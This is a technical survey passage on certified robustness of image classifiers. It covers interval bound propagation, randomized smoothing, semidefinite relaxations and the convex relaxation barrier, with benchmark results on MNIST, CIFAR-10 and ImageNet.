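All three errors are lower than Wong and Kolter's on both MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network of the same kind had a lower clean error, 39%, and nearly the same error under attack, 68%, but the method could not certify it at all. The CIFAR-10 result compares well with that of the random-projection method, whose small network had a certified error of 79% and a clean error of 72% at the slightly larger radius of 8/255.

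The learned multipliers account for only part of the improvement. As a baseline, Dvijotham and colleagues trained with a "constant" verifier that always outputs zero, which reduces the bound to plain interval arithmetic. With all the weight on the bound, this gave certified errors of 5.00% on MNIST, 45.92% on SVHN and 72.21% on CIFAR-10. Using a second network as a learned verifier lowered these to, at best, 4.44%, 41.52% and 70.79%, a gain of less than one and a half points on CIFAR-10.

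### What each method costs

Dvijotham and colleagues matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result in 6 minutes, compared with the original five hours. They estimated the speedup at about 25 times after allowing for their faster graphics card. Their own best result took 20 minutes. The random-projection method took 74 seconds per epoch on the small MNIST network, or about 74 minutes for the full 60 epochs. Training its CIFAR-10 ResNet took about 28 hours. The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differed, and DeepMind did not train anything as large as the ResNet.

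Most of DeepMind's advantage probably comes from how it computes the limits ℓ and u. Wong and Kolter's formula evaluates a dual bound for every hidden unit, and random projections reduce this computation but don't eliminate it. DeepMind uses interval arithmetic instead, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The resulting limits are often looser, but the predictor can adapt to them during training.

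### Randomized smoothing

Neither method came close to scaling to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wong and colleagues joked about the irony that their paper on scaling stopped at CIFAR-10. Kolter's group then tried an approach that doesn't analyze the network's layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) built on work by Lecuyer and colleagues, who had produced the first ImageNet certificates. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote, and the certificate applies to that vote rather than to the network itself.

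Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B an upper bound for every other class. The vote cannot change under any perturbation with Euclidean (ℓ2) length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes this becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The worst network consistent with p_A has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attack. Against that network, a perturbation of length d lowers the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is below R. No larger radius is provable from the class probabilities alone.

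The exact probabilities cannot be computed for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of 500 sampled test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The radius is small by the ℓ∞ standard of the earlier methods. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 coordinates, so the largest ℓ∞ ball inside the ℓ2 ball has a radius of only 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

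On CIFAR-10, smoothing Wong and colleagues' small ResNet architecture gave higher certified ℓ2 accuracy than their training method did at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the heavy regularization that Wong and colleagues' training imposes, which had also motivated cascades. A smoothed network only has to classify well under noise, so it can use its full capacity.

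Smoothing has since become the most widely used probabilistic method because deterministic certificates scale poorly to large networks, according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). When a diffusion model removes the noise before classification, smoothing with σ = 0.5 now certifies 64.4% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. The choice of σ remains a compromise between small and large radii. At σ = 0.5 and with 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.6, so no image is certified at radius 2. Doubling σ raises the share of images certified at radius 2 to 24%, but lowers the share at radius 0.5 to 47.8%.

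## DeepMind's interval bound propagation: a loose bound that trained better networks

Dvijotham and colleagues had used plain interval arithmetic only as a baseline, but on CIFAR-10 it did almost as well as their learned verifier. In October 2018, several of the same DeepMind researchers dropped the learned verifier and trained on interval bounds alone. Their method, described in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), got lower certified errors than Wong and colleagues' method at most radii. The ETH Zurich group's DiffAI had already trained on interval bounds, but the DeepMind group added a way to keep the training stable.

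### The bound and its cost

To pass intervals through a layer of weights, Gowal and colleagues describe each one by its center μ and its radius r:

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′, and the ReLU applies to each of them directly. In the small network from earlier sections, μ = (0, 0), r = (1, 1) and every entry of |W₁| is 1. Both hidden inputs therefore get center 0 and radius 2, which is the range [−2, 2] found before.

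Each layer takes two matrix products, so the whole computation takes about two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with normal training, 3.5 seconds with interval training, 8.5 seconds with training against a seven-step PGD attack, and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method using 50 random projections.

Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bound slightly by merging the last layer with the margin. Suppose a hidden unit z lies between 0 and 2, the true class scores 2z + 1 and a rival scores z. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for the true class and at most 2 for the rival, so the guaranteed margin is −1. But the margin is z + 1, which is at least 1. Because the last layer is linear, they can always do this subtraction on the weights first and then apply interval arithmetic to the result.

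### Raising ε slowly

The training loss mixes two terms:

κ · loss(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The worst-case scores put the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. Then κ falls gradually to 1/2 or 0, whichever works better, while ε rises to a final value that may exceed the radius used in testing. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN it was 10% larger, and on MNIST a single network trained at 0.4 gave the best results at test radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

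Raising ε slowly was essential. In a test on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without this gradual increase got above 11.35% accuracy, the score from answering "1" for every image. The rule r′ = |W|r may explain why. Under the usual random initialization, the weights of a layer with n inputs have a typical size of √(2/n), so the layer multiplies the radius by about 1.13√n. For 512 inputs that is a factor of about 25, while the values stay about the same size. After a few layers the intervals are too wide to be informative. Mirman and colleagues note that in networks as deep as ResNet-18 the widths can overflow the computer's number format before the loss is computed. Starting near ε = 0 keeps the intervals narrow while the network learns to classify, and training can then limit their width as ε grows.

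The other refinements mattered less. In the same MNIST test, merging the last layer lowered a small network's certified error by 3.9 points. Using cross-entropy instead of a separate penalty on each margin lowered it by 4.4 points, and making both changes lowered it by 5.2. Larger networks gained less from either.

### Certified errors beside Carnegie Mellon's

DeepMind's researchers used Wong and colleagues' method to retrain networks with the same architectures. To avoid favoring either bound, they measured both sets of networks with Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image and using a linear program when time ran out. They counted any image still unsettled as an error. The table gives errors in percent, with those from interval bounds in a separate column.

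| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean | Certified, intervals only | Certified, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | intervals | 1.06 | 2.92 | 2.23 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and colleagues | 1.08 | – | 3.01 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | intervals | 1.66 | 8.21 | 8.05 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Wong and colleagues | 13.52 | – | 26.92 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | intervals | 14.82 | 39.35 | 37.60 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Wong and colleagues | 18.10 | – | 37.96 |
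| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | intervals | 29.84 | 55.88 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wong and colleagues | 36.01 | – | 49.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | intervals | 50.51 | 68.44 | 67.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wong and colleagues | 71.03 | – | 79.21 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | intervals | 84.04 | 93.87 | – |

Interval training did best at large radii. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it cut the certified error by more than two thirds and the clean error by even more. The exact solver evaluated both networks, so the difference is not an artifact of the verifier.

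At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the two methods tied in DeepMind's comparison, but only when DeepMind used its largest network, with 230,000 hidden units. DeepMind could not run Wong and colleagues' method on networks with more than 47,000. The Carnegie Mellon group's own ResNet had reached 46.11% at this radius, measured with their dual bound, so interval training did worse than that network.

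The ImageNet network had 1.8 million hidden units, too many for the exact solver. Interval bounds certified 6.13% of images, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. That is a weak result, but it seems to be the first deterministic ℓ∞ certificate on ImageNet, since Lecuyer and colleagues' earlier guarantees were probabilistic.

DeepMind also reports a PGD error of 65% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with interval training, against 76% for adversarially trained networks of the same sizes. This is weak evidence about the best adversarial training, because Madry and colleagues' own, larger network had an error of 53% under a 20-step attack, and DeepMind's interval-trained network had 60%.

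### Why the loosest bound trained best

Interval arithmetic fails on a network with two hidden units, yet on MNIST, at a perturbation radius of 0.3, it proves robustness for nearly every example that the exact solver can. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to training, which changes the weights until the intervals are tight. In their toy problem with 13 points in the plane, the interval box around the outputs starts far larger than the set of outputs the network can produce, then tightens around that set during training.

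The small network can adapt to interval arithmetic by shrinking its weights on x₂. Its margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂, and x₂ enters the two hidden units with weights 1 and −1. If these weights become a and −a, for some a between 0 and 1, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ stays at 2 because x₁ alone can produce it. The interval bound becomes 2(1 + a), which falls from 4 to 2 as a goes from 1 to 0. At a = 0.2 the guaranteed margin is 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1, so interval arithmetic now proves robustness. The smaller weights reduce the conflict between the two units that had made the bound loose.

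Networks trained on intervals beat those trained on more precise relaxations in both clean and certified accuracy, a result that *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls the paradox of certified training. Adaptation explains why a loose bound can work, but not why it works better than a tighter one, which a network could also adapt to with less distortion.

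Interval training may have produced better networks partly because it is fast enough to run for much longer. DeepMind trained its CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs on 32 processor cores built for machine learning. But speed can't be the whole explanation. With only 350 epochs, the certified error at 8/255 was 71.70%, well below the 79.21% from Wong and colleagues' method. Interval training also did better at equal network size in every comparison except CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

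Jovanović and colleagues, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), look instead at how the loss changes with the weights. They argue that continuity and sensitivity matter as well as tightness. A loss is continuous if a tiny change in the weights never makes it jump, and its sensitivity is how erratically it responds to such changes. High sensitivity suggests many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

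The lower bound in DeepPoly, a precise relaxation from ETH Zurich, can jump. DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ x, whichever leaves less area under the upper line. With input limits of −1.01 and 1, it uses z ≥ 0. With −0.99 and 1, it uses z ≥ x, and the lowest output it allows drops from 0 to −0.99. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Wong and Kolter's slope is always u/(u − ℓ), which changes smoothly with the limits ℓ and u, but those limits depend on the weights, and a deep network multiplies many such ratios together. An interval limit, by contrast, is piecewise linear in any single weight.

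Jovanović and colleagues support the argument with experiments on a range of relaxations. They also tried modifying relaxations to fix one bad property, but this often made another worse. A more direct test is to keep the tight relaxation and smooth the loss, for instance by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* takes this approach, and its success would be hard to explain if tightness were the problem. The paper also notes that the best recent methods deliberately shrink the interval bounds, which makes them tighter but no longer sound, and get better networks. Tightness seems to help as long as the loss stays easy to optimize.

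Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as one likes and has interval bounds as close as one likes to the function's true range. A year later they proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. The results are compatible because the first guarantees only an approximation. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the network or that the network will be of a practical size. De Palma cites further work showing that networks suited to tighter relaxations can represent more. Intervals are therefore at a disadvantage in representation, which makes the explanation from optimization more convincing.

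### What interval training costs in accuracy

Shrinking weights to narrow the intervals also removes information. When x₁ = 0 in the small network, z₁ + z₂ equals a|x₂|. Lowering a from 1 to 0.2 makes the proof work, but the network then responds to x₂ only a fifth as strongly.

Training can also narrow the intervals by switching units off. A ReLU that is inactive throughout the ball has the interval [0, 0] and adds no radius to the next layer, while one that is always active passes on its full radius. The triangle relaxation is exact in both cases, so training on it doesn't favor inactive units in this way. Gowal and colleagues did not count inactive units, but they found that most first-layer weights in their networks were close to zero, and concluded that interval training strongly limits a network's capacity. On MNIST, the filters from Wong and colleagues' method were even sparser, so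 sparse weights are not unique to interval training.

Interval training sharply reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval-trained network misclassified 50.5% of unperturbed images, compared with 20.3% for a PGD-trained network and 16.7% for a normally trained one. On ImageNet, clean error rose from 49% to 84%.

### Faster schedules and mixed losses

Work since 2018 has mostly kept the intervals and tried to reduce this drawback. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the hidden units but bounds the final margins with CROWN, a method that carries linear upper and lower bounds back through the network. During training it can shift gradually from these bounds to plain intervals. In 2021 Shi and colleagues addressed the exploding radii by choosing initial weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. They also added batch normalization and a penalty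 that stabilizes the early epochs. These changes made long schedules unnecessary. DeepMind had raised ε over about 1,600 epochs on CIFAR-10, whereas De Palma raises it over 80.

A larger improvement came from giving up soundness during training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes the main variants:

- SABR (2023) runs an attack, then propagates intervals from a small box around the point it finds instead of from the whole ball.
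- TAPS (2023) splits the network in two, uses intervals for the first part, and runs an attack on the second part inside the resulting box.
- MTL-IBP (2024) adds the two losses, with weight 1 − α on the loss under attack and α on the interval loss.

After training, a complete verifier has to supply the proof, which may take up to ten minutes or more per image.

Much less interval training is needed at a small radius than at a large one. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses a SABR box with 1% of the full radius, and α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 the values are 70% and 0.5. This is probably because a complete verifier can make up for loose intervals at 2/255 but not at 8/255, where the network must be trained to keep the intervals tight.

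Comparing these methods is difficult because each group tuned its own. In 2025 Mao and colleagues published CTBench, which reimplements the methods in one library and tunes each systematically. The table gives CTBench's results for CIFAR-10, along with DeepMind's original results and the newest ones. The figures are accuracies in percent, as is now customary. All the certified accuracies except SortNet's come from a complete verifier.

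| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, DeepMind 2018 | 70.16 | 50.02 | 49.49 | 32.04 |
| Intervals, CTBench | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60 | 53.97 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS, CTBench | 77.05 | 64.21 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
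| CC-Dist, February 2026 | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT, June 2026 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet, 2022 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

Since 2018, certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by 15 points and clean accuracy by 9. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than 4 points, mostly from better training with plain intervals. In CTBench, intervals, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are all within 0.2 points of one another in certified accuracy at 8/255.

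*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) is even more skeptical. It retuned four methods across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, whereas earlier comparisons had used one setting per method. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best trade-offs, and the two oldest, interval bound propagation and CROWN-IBP, were the best options for higher clean accuracy. Later researchers had dropped DeepMind's gradual shift of κ from clean to worst-case loss as unnecessary, but restoring it was one of the changes that most improved the old methods. At 2/255, retuning raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost 6 points over the best published result.

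The same study found that published accuracies are generally too high, because researchers commonly tune on the test images. Every method it tested did worse when tuned on separate images. The table's CTBench and CC-Dist figures both come from tuning on the test images.

SortNet leads at 8/255 without using intervals or any other convex relaxation. Its architecture guarantees that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a margin above 2ε is enough to certify a prediction. SortNet does much worse at 2/255, and it is unclear why it has such an advantage at the larger radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius.

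### Learning from robust teachers

The two newest methods in the table start from a network trained only against PGD attacks and use it as the teacher for a student network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student's last hidden layer to resemble the teacher's, both at an attacked image and at the student's interval limits, while a mixed loss keeps the student verifiable. At 2/255 the teacher had a clean accuracy of 88%, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Over six runs, learning from the teacher raised the student's clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and its certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255 clean accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy didn't change measurably.

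AD-CERT, the method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and adds the ordinary interval loss. This may help because the probabilities set a finite target, whereas the usual loss under attack keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it gets.

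As of June 2026, AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at both radii, though CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy. AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy over CC-Dist was about half a point or less. When the two were trained with the same teacher and settings, the lead was over 5 points at 2/255, but CC-Dist did much worse there than in De Palma's own experiments, so the shared setup probably didn't suit CC-Dist. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and ε = 1/255, CC-Dist certifies 14% of images, compared with DeepMind's 6% in 2018.

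Better verifiers would add little to these results at the larger radius. AD-CERT's network at 8/255 withstands AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 36.7% of test images, and the verifier certifies 35.8%, leaving less than a percentage point undecided. Its teacher withstands the same attacks on 42.0% of images and classifies 73.6% of clean images correctly, 20 points more than the student. But the verifier failed to certify the teacher on any of the ten images tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

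## Stanford's semidefinite relaxation for networks it was not trained with

In November 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues published a second semidefinite relaxation for what they call foreign networks, which are trained without the relaxation. Unlike their first certificate, it handles any number of layers and computes a separate bound for each image, but it is far too slow to use in training.

### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

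The relaxation begins with an exact description of the ReLU. The equation z = max(0, x) holds if and only if

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0.

The last condition forces z to be either 0 or x, and the two inequalities then make it the larger one. Limits on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint. The value x lies between ℓ and u exactly when (x − ℓ)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (ℓ + u)x − ℓu.

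For a network with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues stack the constant 1, all the inputs and all the hidden outputs into one vector v. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v. Each condition above is linear in the entries of P, and so is the margin. The only difficult requirement left is that P have rank one. As in their first certificate, they replace it with the weaker requirement that P have no negative eigenvalues. Here they also require the first entry of P to be 1.

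### What the relaxation allows

As before, P is a table of inner products, so each quantity in the network is represented by a vector. A unit vector e represents the constant 1, and the value of a quantity x is the inner product x · e. In the real network every vector lies along the line through e, but the relaxation also lets the vectors point in other directions.

The quadratic condition becomes z · (z − x) = 0, a right angle between z and z − x. By Thales's theorem, z then lies on the sphere that has x as a diameter. The sphere has its center at x/2 and a radius of |x|/2, so

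z · e ≤ (x · e + |x|)/2.

If x lies along e, the right-hand side is exactly max(0, x). If x tilts away from e while its value x · e stays the same, its length |x| grows and the bound gets looser. The constraint |x|² ≤ (ℓ + u)(x · e) − ℓu limits this length by confining x to a ball whose diameter runs from ℓe to ue.

The semidefinite relaxation improves on the triangle relaxation only when several units share inputs. For a single ReLU, inserting the greatest permitted length gives an upper limit that passes through the same two end points as the triangle's upper edge. This limit coincides with the edge when ℓ = −u and otherwise lies above it between those points.

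The small network from earlier sections has two such units, with inputs a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ and margin 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. Applying the sphere bound to each unit and adding gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (|a₁| + |a₂|)/2,

where z₁, z₂ and x₁ are values and |a₁| and |a₂| are lengths of vectors. Each length can reach 2 on its own, and allowing both to do so at once would give the triangle relaxation's bound of 3. But a₁ is longest when the vectors for x₁ and x₂ point the same way, and then a₂ has length zero. The parallelogram law makes this precise:

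|a₁|² + |a₂|² = 2|x₁|² + 2|x₂|² ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. Since x₁ is at most 1, z₁ + z₂ is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The relaxation reaches this value when the vector for x₁ equals e and the vector for x₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The guaranteed margin is therefore 0.09, so the network is provably robust.

Stanford's first certificate gave the same number here, but it subtracted 2.41 at every input. At (−5, 0) the new relaxation subtracts only 0.2, because the vectors can tilt only slightly within the ball around −5e. The triangle relaxation subtracts nothing there. Later variants add the triangle's upper edge as a constraint in the semidefinite program.

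### The gap for random weights

The advantage over the linear program can grow with the size of the network. Proposition 1 of the paper considers d inputs between −1 and 1 and m hidden units, with every weight chosen at random to be 1 or −1. The quantity to bound is the sum of the hidden outputs. The linear program's value is at least md/2, while the semidefinite program's is, with very high probability, at most a constant times

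m√d + d√m.

The first claim follows from the range of each hidden input, which is −d to d. When all the inputs are 0, the triangle relaxation still lets every hidden output reach d/2.

The second follows from the right angles. For each unit, |zᵢ|² = zᵢ · aᵢ, where aᵢ is the vector for the unit's input. Let S be the sum of the |zᵢ|², and let σ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The d input vectors have length at most 1, so adding the equations gives S ≤ σ√d · √S, and so √S ≤ σ√d. The sum of m hidden values is at most √m · √S, which is at most σ√(md). For random signs, σ is about √m + √d, and multiplying out gives the formula above.

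With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the linear program gives a bound of at least 196,000, and the semidefinite program gives at most about 31,500. Setting each input to the sign of the sum of its weights gives about 14,000, so the true maximum is at least that large. The semidefinite bound is therefore at most a little over twice the true maximum, while the linear bound is at least six times the true maximum. This example shows how much joint constraints can tighten a bound, but it doesn't predict the gap on a real network, because trained weights are not random signs.

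### More than one layer

In deeper networks, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, the same conditions apply at every layer, and the matrix P covers all the layers together. The vectors can tilt a little more at each layer, as a chain of two units shows. Let y = ReLU(x) and z = ReLU(y), with x between −1 and 1. In the real network, the second unit leaves y unchanged because y is never negative. At x = 0, both real outputs are 0, but the relaxation allows y to reach 0.5 and z to reach 0.65, so the redundant layer makes the bound looser.

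Limits on the hidden units counteract this. Adding the condition that y lies between 0 and 1 shortens y's vector and lowers the limit on z from 0.65 to 0.60. Raghunathan and colleagues use interval arithmetic to compute limits on the units in every hidden layer. The program still has a finite optimum without these limits, but in their experiments it then failed to certify more than 90% of images.

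Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that removing these limits changed the bound little and made the program much easier to solve. Standard solvers rely on there being a permitted P whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. As depth increases, the highest value that P's smallest eigenvalue can reach shrinks toward zero. On networks with 20 units per layer, the solver succeeded on the 2018 program in 98% of cases at eight layers, 14% at ten and none at twelve. Without limits on the hidden layers, it succeeded every time at twelve layers and in 66% of cases at sixteen.

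Ueda and colleagues write that earlier researchers had inherited the limits "without solid reasons". That is unfair, because the 2018 paper gives both the geometric argument and the experimental result. Both findings may be correct. Ueda and colleagues compared the bounds only on cases that every method could solve, which excluded almost all the deep networks, and they measured changes in the bound rather than the share of images certified. Their networks also had much narrower layers than the Stanford networks.

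### Three networks, three certificates

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 units; the Stanford group had trained one using its own earlier bound, and the Carnegie Mellon group had trained the other using its own. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was adversarially trained against a 40-step PGD attack with ε = 0.3. For each network, the table gives the share of 1,000 test images that the PGD attack caused it to misclassify at ε = 0.1, and the share that each of three certificates failed to prove robust.

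| | Trained on the first Stanford bound | Trained on the linear-programming bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| First Stanford certificate | 35% | 93% | – |

The new relaxation gave the best certificate on every network, and even improved on the bound that each of the first two had been trained to satisfy. (The first certificate does not apply to the third network.)

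The PGD-trained network is the most informative case. The linear program certified none of its images, while the new relaxation certified 82%. Under the new relaxation, it has the lowest certified error of the three networks, although it was not trained to be easy to certify. The comparison may slightly understate the linear program's performance, because Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic to compute the limits on the hidden units. They did this so that both relaxations would start from the same limits, but Wong and Kolter's method computes tighter ones.

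For 9% of the images, the PGD-trained network withstood the attack but the relaxation did not certify them. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, after the attack, the true class led its nearest rival by an average of 1.2 for uncertified images, compared with 4.5 for certified ones. Given this smaller margin, they suggest that stronger attacks might succeed on many of the uncertified images.

Later evidence suggests that the gap came mostly from looseness in the bound. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues used an equivalent relaxation with tighter limits on the hidden units in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). On 500 test images, it certified 91.0% for the same network, while 93.4% withstood PGD. Only 2.4% were undecided, so most of the images in the original gap were probably robust. Their linear program certified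 only 26.6%.

On a four-core processor, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, five times as long as the linear program, so 1,000 images would take 17 days on one such machine. The matrix P for the PGD-trained network has 1,135 rows and columns. A convolutional network like Wong and Kolter's would need more than 5,000, which was too many for the standard solvers. Wong and Kolter's network already had a certified error of 5.82% on the full MNIST test set, so on this task, choosing a suitable architecture and training it for a fast bound still gave a much stronger guarantee than applying a slow bound to a network that was not trained for it.

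### When the relaxation is exact

The relaxation gives the true optimum when its best vectors all lie along e. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies when this happens in a modified problem, where the attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

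Suppose the network is a single ReLU, the input is −1 and the target is 1. With ρ = 0.8, the output must be at least 0.2, so the input has to move by 1.2. The relaxation gives 1.04, because the input vector can move a shorter distance by tilting away from the direction of e. For a fixed input vector, the outputs that the relaxation permits form a cap of a sphere. Part of this cap must lie within ρ of the target, which confines the input vector to a region bounded by a hyperboloid, the surface formed by rotating a hyperbola around the direction of e. The relaxation is exact if the point of this region nearest to the original input lies on the hyperboloid's axis. In this example, Zhang's theorem shows that the relaxation is exact for ρ below 0.5 and loose from 0.5 up to 1. When ρ is 1 or more, the original output is already close enough to the target, so the true distance is zero and the relaxation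 is exact again.

Zhang extends the result to one hidden layer and calls the assumptions mild. But except in the trivial case where no change is needed, they require every entry of the target to be larger than ρ. Every hidden unit must then be active at any acceptable input, which makes the original problem convex and easy to solve without the relaxation. Ordinary certification corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit, and in that case Zhang found the relaxation generally loose even for one layer. For the small network, for example, the bound is 2.41 and the true maximum is 2.

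The relaxation is exact even less often with several layers. Zhang explains this with the same chain of two units. With one layer, the target confines the unit's output to a ball, whose nearest point to the origin lies on the axis. With two, the target confines the first unit's output to a region bounded by a hyperboloid, and points off the axis can be almost as close to the origin as the hyperboloid's tip, so a tilted vector can more easily give a better value. In an experiment on a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in up to 100% of 1,000 cases with only the first layer, depending on ρ, and in none with two or more. The algorithm could in principle have missed an exact solution, though Zhang reports that it consistently found one when the relaxation was tight.

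The exactness conditions from Dvijotham and colleagues apply to the certification problem directly. For one hidden layer with output weights c, let g be the gradient of the objective at a locally worst input and let s contain the distances of the hidden inputs from zero. The relaxation is exact if

diag(|g|/ε) − Wᵀ diag(max(c, 0)/(2s)) W

has no negative eigenvalues. The condition favors inputs where the gradient is large in every coordinate and no hidden unit is close to switching. In the small network, the maximum of z₁ + z₂ at (1, 0) has g = (2, 0) and s = (1, 1), and the matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The test fails because changing x₂ has no effect on the sum there. The relaxation can therefore tilt the vector for x₂ freely, which is how it reaches 2.41. Dvijotham and colleagues prove a similar condition for deeper networks and argue that adversarial training, which tends to make a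 network more linear near its training images, should help satisfy it.

The theory has advanced slowly since then. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended Zhang's alignment test to DeepSDP, a related method that encloses the set of possible outputs. Their results cover only one hidden layer, and for box-shaped input sets they require each hidden unit to depend on a different single input. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) instead tightens the program itself by repeatedly adding linear constraints that exclude the current false optimum, which shrinks the gap toward zero.

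A bound can certify an image without being exact, as long as it has the right sign. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) applied a low-rank version of the Stanford relaxation to an adversarially trained network. They certified 76.2% of images against Euclidean perturbations, while methods based on the linear program certified 20.9%. At most 77.4% of the images could be robust, because PGD had broken the rest.

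## How tight a linear-programming certificate can be

Raghunathan and colleagues had certified no images on their PGD-trained network with the linear program, but they had used interval arithmetic to compute the limits on the hidden units. Loose limits make large triangles, so the failure might have been due more to the limits than to the relaxation. In 2019 Salman and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and UCLA, tested the relaxation at its tightest by solving every linear program exactly, including those for the limits. Most of the gap remained on networks not trained for certification, and they called this limit on tightness the convex relaxation barrier.

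### One ceiling for many methods

The barrier applies to every method that relaxes each activation separately, as a function of its own input. For a ReLU, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle. Most fast methods instead bound the ReLU with one line above and one below, so they can substitute these lines backward from the output to the input without a solver. Wong and Kolter's formula with fixed α, Fast-Lin and ETH Zurich's DeepZ all use parallel lines and give the same bounds. CROWN and DeepPoly allow the two lines to have different slopes, and they also give the same bounds as each other. Interval arithmetic also discards the connections between layers.

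None of these methods can give a tighter certificate than the linear program with the best possible limits. Narrower limits give a triangle that lies inside the old one, so the tightest limits in one layer lead to the tightest limits in the next. Switching to the dual does not tighten the certificate, because Salman and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. DeepMind's dual starts from the exact problem, but its best possible bound is the same.

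The small network from earlier sections, with margin 2.5 − z₁ − z₂, is an example of this barrier. The triangle relaxation fails to certify it even though the limits on its hidden units are already exact, so no method of this kind can certify it.

### Twenty-two years of computing

The tightest bounds require solving two linear programs for every hidden unit on every image. Salman and colleagues solved about 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years.

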